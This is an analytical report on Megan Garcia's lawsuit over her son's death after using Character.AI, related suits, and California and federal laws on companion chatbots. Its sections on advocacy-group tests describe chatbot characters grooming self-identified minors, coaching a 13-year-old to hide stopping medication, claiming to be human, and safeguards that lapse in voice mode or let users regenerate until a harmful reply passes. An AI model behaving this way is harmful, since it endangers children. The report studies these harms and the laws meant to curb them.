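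Under the terms announced after the auction, the company will not transfer under-18 accounts or their data. Adult users' accounts and chat histories will go to the new owner, which plans to keep running the app. The company rejected descriptions of the deal as a sale of user data to a data buyer.

The exclusion gives Garcia part of what she had asked the court for, a limit on the use of minors' data. She had also asked for the company's AI models to be deleted, but the sale includes them. If she was right that the company trained them on children's conversations, the buyer will benefit from that training even without the chats.

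The company is also seeking to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. People who say the app harmed them may therefore have to seek payment from the sale proceeds or from another defendant, such as Google.

### Later lawsuits

Other families brought similar claims against Character Technologies. The Colorado family sued the same five defendants as Garcia, including Google. In another case, the parents of a girl identified as T.S. said they had blocked internet access with Google's parental controls and vetted every app she requested, but discovered in August 2025 that she had been using Character.AI. Their account, in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2025*, would counter an objection the defendants had raised against Garcia, that she never claimed to have turned on parental restrictions.

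Families have also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in California in August 2025, after his suicide. A Canadian mother sued there in June 2026 over her daughter's death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*.

States have also begun to sue. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. At least six more states sued OpenAI on October 14. As of October 25, Moen had found no ruling in any of the state cases against OpenAI. These cases rely on consumer-protection law, which usually lets a state win by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death.

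## The campaign for laws on companion chatbots

While her lawsuit was pending, Garcia pressed legislators to regulate companion chatbots. On September 16, 2025, she testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Six weeks later, its chair, Josh Hawley of Missouri, introduced a bill to keep minors off such chatbots.

### Her testimony to the Senate

Garcia told the senators that dependence like her son's was a business goal. She said AI companies and their investors had long understood that "capturing our children's emotional dependence means market dominance". She cited design choices as evidence: human-like mannerisms, constant validation of the user's feelings, long conversations, memory of what children confide, and characters that are always available and act possessive. These features plausibly keep people talking, and the company needed people to come back, but they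 don't prove that anyone there set out to make children dependent. Proving that would take internal documents that no trial examined.

Garcia asked Congress to protect state product liability and consumer protection law, the kind of law her own case relied on, and to prohibit "romantic or sensual" output to children. She wanted companies to provide age assurance (any method of checking or estimating a user's age), safety testing and crisis protocols. She also wanted parents to have access to their children's data, a request that grew out of the dispute over Sewell's last messages. Finally, she asked Congress to make clear that the First Amendment is no defense for exploiting children through AI, and to keep investigating the industry.

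Congress could grant most of these requests by statute, but not the one about the First Amendment, because courts decide what the Constitution protects. At most, it could write a law narrow enough for courts to uphold, such as one limited to sexual material.

Garcia (2025) went further in written answers to Senator Cory Booker after the hearing, saying that developers should have to show before launch that a chatbot does not facilitate death or violence, and should recall one already on the market if they cannot. She also supported a ban on forced arbitration, which sends disputes to a private forum instead of a court. She pointed out that developers already detect prompts that might expose them to copyright claims, and argued that they could also detect prompts about self-harm. That is fair for explicit statements, but a phrase like "come home" is much harder to detect because it is alarming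 only in context.

### The tests she cited

Garcia cited reports by two advocacy groups to show that her son's experience was not isolated. For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), which ParentsTogether Action produced with the Heat Initiative, adult researchers opened Character.AI accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. They chose ten popular characters for each child and talked to each character for 15 minutes, giving the child's age in the first five minutes. They then held longer conversations with the 26 characters that offered their own ideas and expressed curiosity about the user.

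In about 50 hours, the researchers logged 669 harmful responses. They classed 296 as grooming or sexual exploitation, 173 as emotional manipulation, 98 as violence or self-harm, 58 as mental health risks and 44 as racism or hate speech. One character told a supposed 13-year-old how to hide from her parents that she had stopped taking her antidepressants.

The report's average of one harmful response every five minutes is not an estimate of what a typical child would see, because the researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves and dropped the less engaging characters. They also counted each reply separately, so a single long role-play could add many to the total. The tests are better evidence about the company's safeguards, because the researchers set up their accounts after the company had announced its protections for teenagers, and the characters still behaved this way when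 the researchers gave a child's age both at registration and in the chat.

The other report, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), rated Character.AI an "unacceptable" risk and said nobody under 18 should use it. Its testers posed as teenagers and adults and tried to draw out harmful replies. The app refused many prompts from the teen accounts, but some testers found that the safeguards seemed to disappear in voice mode. In one voice conversation, a character engaged in sexual behavior with a tester who had said they were 14.

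Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said in Pluribus News' *Safety group to legislators* that getting around the guardrails was "all too easy". He was answering an objection developers sometimes make, that safety testers have to work hard to get such results. But the group was not a neutral tester, because it was backing chatbot bills in California and New York when it published its findings, according to *New report finds AI companion chatbots 'failing the most basic tests'*. Its assessment, which Garcia cited, also relies partly on her own case. It gives Sewell's death as one reason for opposing use by minors and states as fact that a chatbot encouraged him to take his life.

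### California's SB 243

Garcia campaigned for SB 243, a California bill by State Senator Steve Padilla. She appeared with him at a press conference and testified at several hearings, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office. The bill passed the Assembly 59 to 1 and the Senate 33 to 3. The wide margins make it hard to tell how much her testimony mattered, but Padilla's office cited her son's death to explain why the bill was needed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

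The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to users in the state. It defines one as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. This definition could cover a general assistant as well as an app like Character.AI, because it depends on what the system can do. The bill excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and smart speakers that do not sustain a relationship.

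Some duties apply whatever the user's age. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the company must clearly say that it is not. The company must also warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. It must have a protocol for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

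If the company knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI. It must repeat this reminder and suggest a break at least every three hours of continuing conversation. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct".

From July 1, 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. The law also lets anyone injured by a violation sue without waiting for the state. They can seek a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

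An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that might encourage excessive use, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB243* (2025). The enacted law has no such rule. The dropped restriction was the part of the bill closest to Garcia's argument about designed dependence. The remaining provisions mostly concern warnings and crises.

After the signing, Garcia said in the release from Padilla's office that California had stopped companion chatbots from discussing suicide with children and vulnerable people. The law requires a protocol for preventing such content but does not guarantee that the protocol will work.

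### What SB 243 would have required in a case like Sewell's

Suppose a 14-year-old in California had the conversations alleged in Garcia's complaint after SB 243 took effect. Character.AI would clearly be a companion chatbot under the law. But the duties toward minors apply only if the company knows the user is a minor, and the law requires no age check. A true birth date at sign-up would probably be enough to establish that knowledge. It is less clear whether the company "knows" an age that a user has mentioned only to a character. A child who claimed to be an adult might get none of the protections for minors.

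SB 243's suicide protocol would have mattered most. When the boy first told the Daenerys character about suicidal thoughts, the company would have had to refer him to a crisis service. Its protocol would also have had to aim to prevent replies like the ones Garcia alleges, in which the character asked about a plan and dismissed his doubts. The law would not have required the company to end the conversation, have a person review it or tell his parents. The last exchange might not have triggered the protocol, since neither side mentioned death.

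SB 243 leaves a larger gap around the sexual role-play. It covers explicit images and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexual conduct, but a written scene between two fictional characters may be neither. It does not restrict romance. The AI reminders would have been more prominent than the small-type disclaimer Sewell saw, but a child who used the app in shorter sessions might never reach the three-hour mark. The law has no specific rule against a character posing as a therapist.

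His parents could have sued under SB 243, but they would still have had to prove that a violation caused an injury. The law would have given them a specific duty to cite, whereas Garcia had to persuade a judge that the company owed one.

### The vetoed bill and Adam's Law

California legislators passed a stricter bill, *AB 1064* (2025), in the same session. It would have prohibited companies from offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Newsom vetoed the bill even though the Senate had narrowed it to the most harmful behavior.

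A company can comply with SB 243 even if its chatbot sometimes gives harmful replies. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably give such replies, which would have addressed the sexual role-play in Garcia's complaint much better. But an LLM's output is hard to predict, and few companies could have been sure that their chatbot would never give a harmful reply, so the bill might have effectively banned companion chatbots for minors.

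Newsom signed a third bill, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and OpenAI supported it even though his parents are suing the company. The law fills many of the gaps in SB 243 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). A company must either determine users' ages, mainly from a signal sent by the device's operating system or app store, or give everyone the protections meant for children. It must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot. By default, a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits.

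Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be human or to have emotions, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. These rules apply directly to the conversations Sewell allegedly had with the Daenerys character.

Under California's chatbot law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. This is a little weaker than the requirement described in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026), which reported that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot,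 it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. That would help a family in Garcia's position, although the law preserves parents' existing rights to request data and does not guarantee the access she wanted.

Enforcement is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can sue for actual harm, but the law omits the $1,000 minimum in SB 243 and requires serious distress for emotional harm claims. Independent audits are required from 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, a threshold far above Character Technologies' revenue.

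Adam's Law may also leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so the deletion should take effect on January 1, 2027, as California laws normally do. Most of the replacement duties start on July 1, 2027. Read by itself, the law requires no break reminders for minors between those dates and sets no specific limit on sexual output to them. The suicide protocol stays in force throughout.

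### Federal bills and the power of the states

Senator Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, with Democratic and Republican cosponsors. His office lists them in *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*. Garcia spoke in support of the bill at its launch, according to Fox News' *Mother says AI chatbot encouraged 14-year-old son to commit suicide*.

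The bill would go further than California and ban AI companions for minors. According to *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, it would also require chatbots to disclose to all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. It would make it a crime for companies to knowingly or recklessly offer minors chatbots that simulate sexual conduct or encourage suicide. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that companies would have to verify users' ages and could face penalties of up to $100,000, and that the bill allows limited educational uses.

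In April 2026, Garcia, Adam Raine's parents and another mother, Mandi Furniss, wrote to leading senators before the Judiciary Committee considered the GUARD Act. Hundreds of others signed the letter, and the four parents planned to attend the session, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026). The committee approved the bill unanimously, and House members introduced a companion bill the same day. K-12 Dive reported that Hawley mentioned Sewell's death during the session. In late June, the GUARD Act was still waiting for a full Senate vote. Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz have introduced a competing bill, the CHATBOT Act.

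Garcia has also fought attempts to stop states from making their own rules. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Garcia wrote to Florida's Senator Ashley Moody that the moratorium would leave families "unprotected from the harms AI poses", as Dupré reported in *Mother of Teen Who Died By Suicide After Interacting with Chatbots*. She argued that state rules and innovation were compatible. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to *States fight Trump's AI push* (2025). Her letter was a small part of the opposition, which included many groups, from child-safety organizations to the Teamsters union.

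Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. According to the National Education Policy Center, the order set up a review to identify "onerous" state AI laws, created a Justice Department task force to sue states, and tied federal broadband money to states' cooperation. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, replied that only Congress can override state laws. The order puts at risk the kind of state rules that Garcia had asked Congress to protect.

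Companies have meanwhile tried to shape the state laws. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that tech companies want states to exempt some key products from the rules.

Garcia also told a Georgia Senate committee about her son's death, and one Republican senator called her case "an earthquake for this country" (Courthouse News, *Georgia lawmakers grapple with AI threats to children*, 2025). In November 2025, she took her warning to the Vatican, where she met Pope Leo XIV (*Pope Leo XIV Meets Catholic Mother Who Lost Son to AI Chatbot*, 2025).

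### Objections to the safeguards

In *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF argued that the federal bill would violate free speech. Garcia addressed the free speech objection in her testimony by saying that an adult who sent a child the messages her son received would be in prison. Her argument is persuasive about sexual messages, but the GUARD Act would also keep a 17-year-old from using a chatbot that offers only sympathy. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding age checks on pornography sites does not settle whether a government can do that. California's rules against romance and excessive flattery could face a similar challenge, since they regulate what a chatbot says. Audits and time limits are easier to defend as rules about the product.

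ITIF also criticized the bill for copying the worst features of existing age-verification systems. A company cannot identify children without checking adults too, and some methods involve handing over an identity document. Garcia asked for "reasonable and privacy preserving" methods, which Common Sense Media considers increasingly feasible. California's device signal is one attempt at such a method. It sends the chatbot company an age bracket instead of a document, but the bracket is only as accurate as the age recorded on the device. Sewell looked for old devices when his parents took his phone. A child who finds an old device set up for an adult could be treated as an adult.

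A ban could also take support away from isolated teenagers. ITIF argued that AI companions can serve minors as therapists, tutors or coaches. Even the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, accepted that they can offer comfort. Common Sense Media acknowledged at least two studies suggesting that companions may ease loneliness, but it considered the evidence weak and thought a general assistant might be less risky to talk to. With so little known about the benefits, California's limits on use seem easier to justify than a complete ban, though the state's rule against encouraging emotional reliance may affect the same lonely teenagers.

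ITIF's complaint that the GUARD Act leaves parents out of the decision is harder to reconcile with Garcia's position. She told Booker that parental controls "may be better than absolutely nothing" but come too late, after the company has designed the product. She wrote that carmakers do not expect drivers to design the emergency brake. She also said she had known to guard her son against social media but knew nothing of the dangers of chatbots, and parents cannot switch on controls for a risk they have never heard of. This is a good argument for safe defaults, but a weaker one for overruling a parent who understands the risks and wants to allow the app. Adam's Law lets parents make that choice, while the GUARD Act, by ITIF's account, would not.

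Reminders that a chatbot is a program may also do little. Character.AI already displayed disclaimers, and Common Sense Media found characters claiming to be real despite them. ParentsTogether Action's adult researchers knew they were talking to chatbots, yet all felt some compulsion to continue longer than they had intended. These are the impressions of a few testers, but they suggest that knowing a chatbot is a program may not be enough to make someone stop. Garcia made a related complaint that the app's filter hid a harmful reply but let the child keep asking for another until one got through.

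A crisis referral has a better chance of helping, because it gives the user somewhere else to turn. From 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report how many of these referrals they make, but not whether anyone called the hotline or what happened next.
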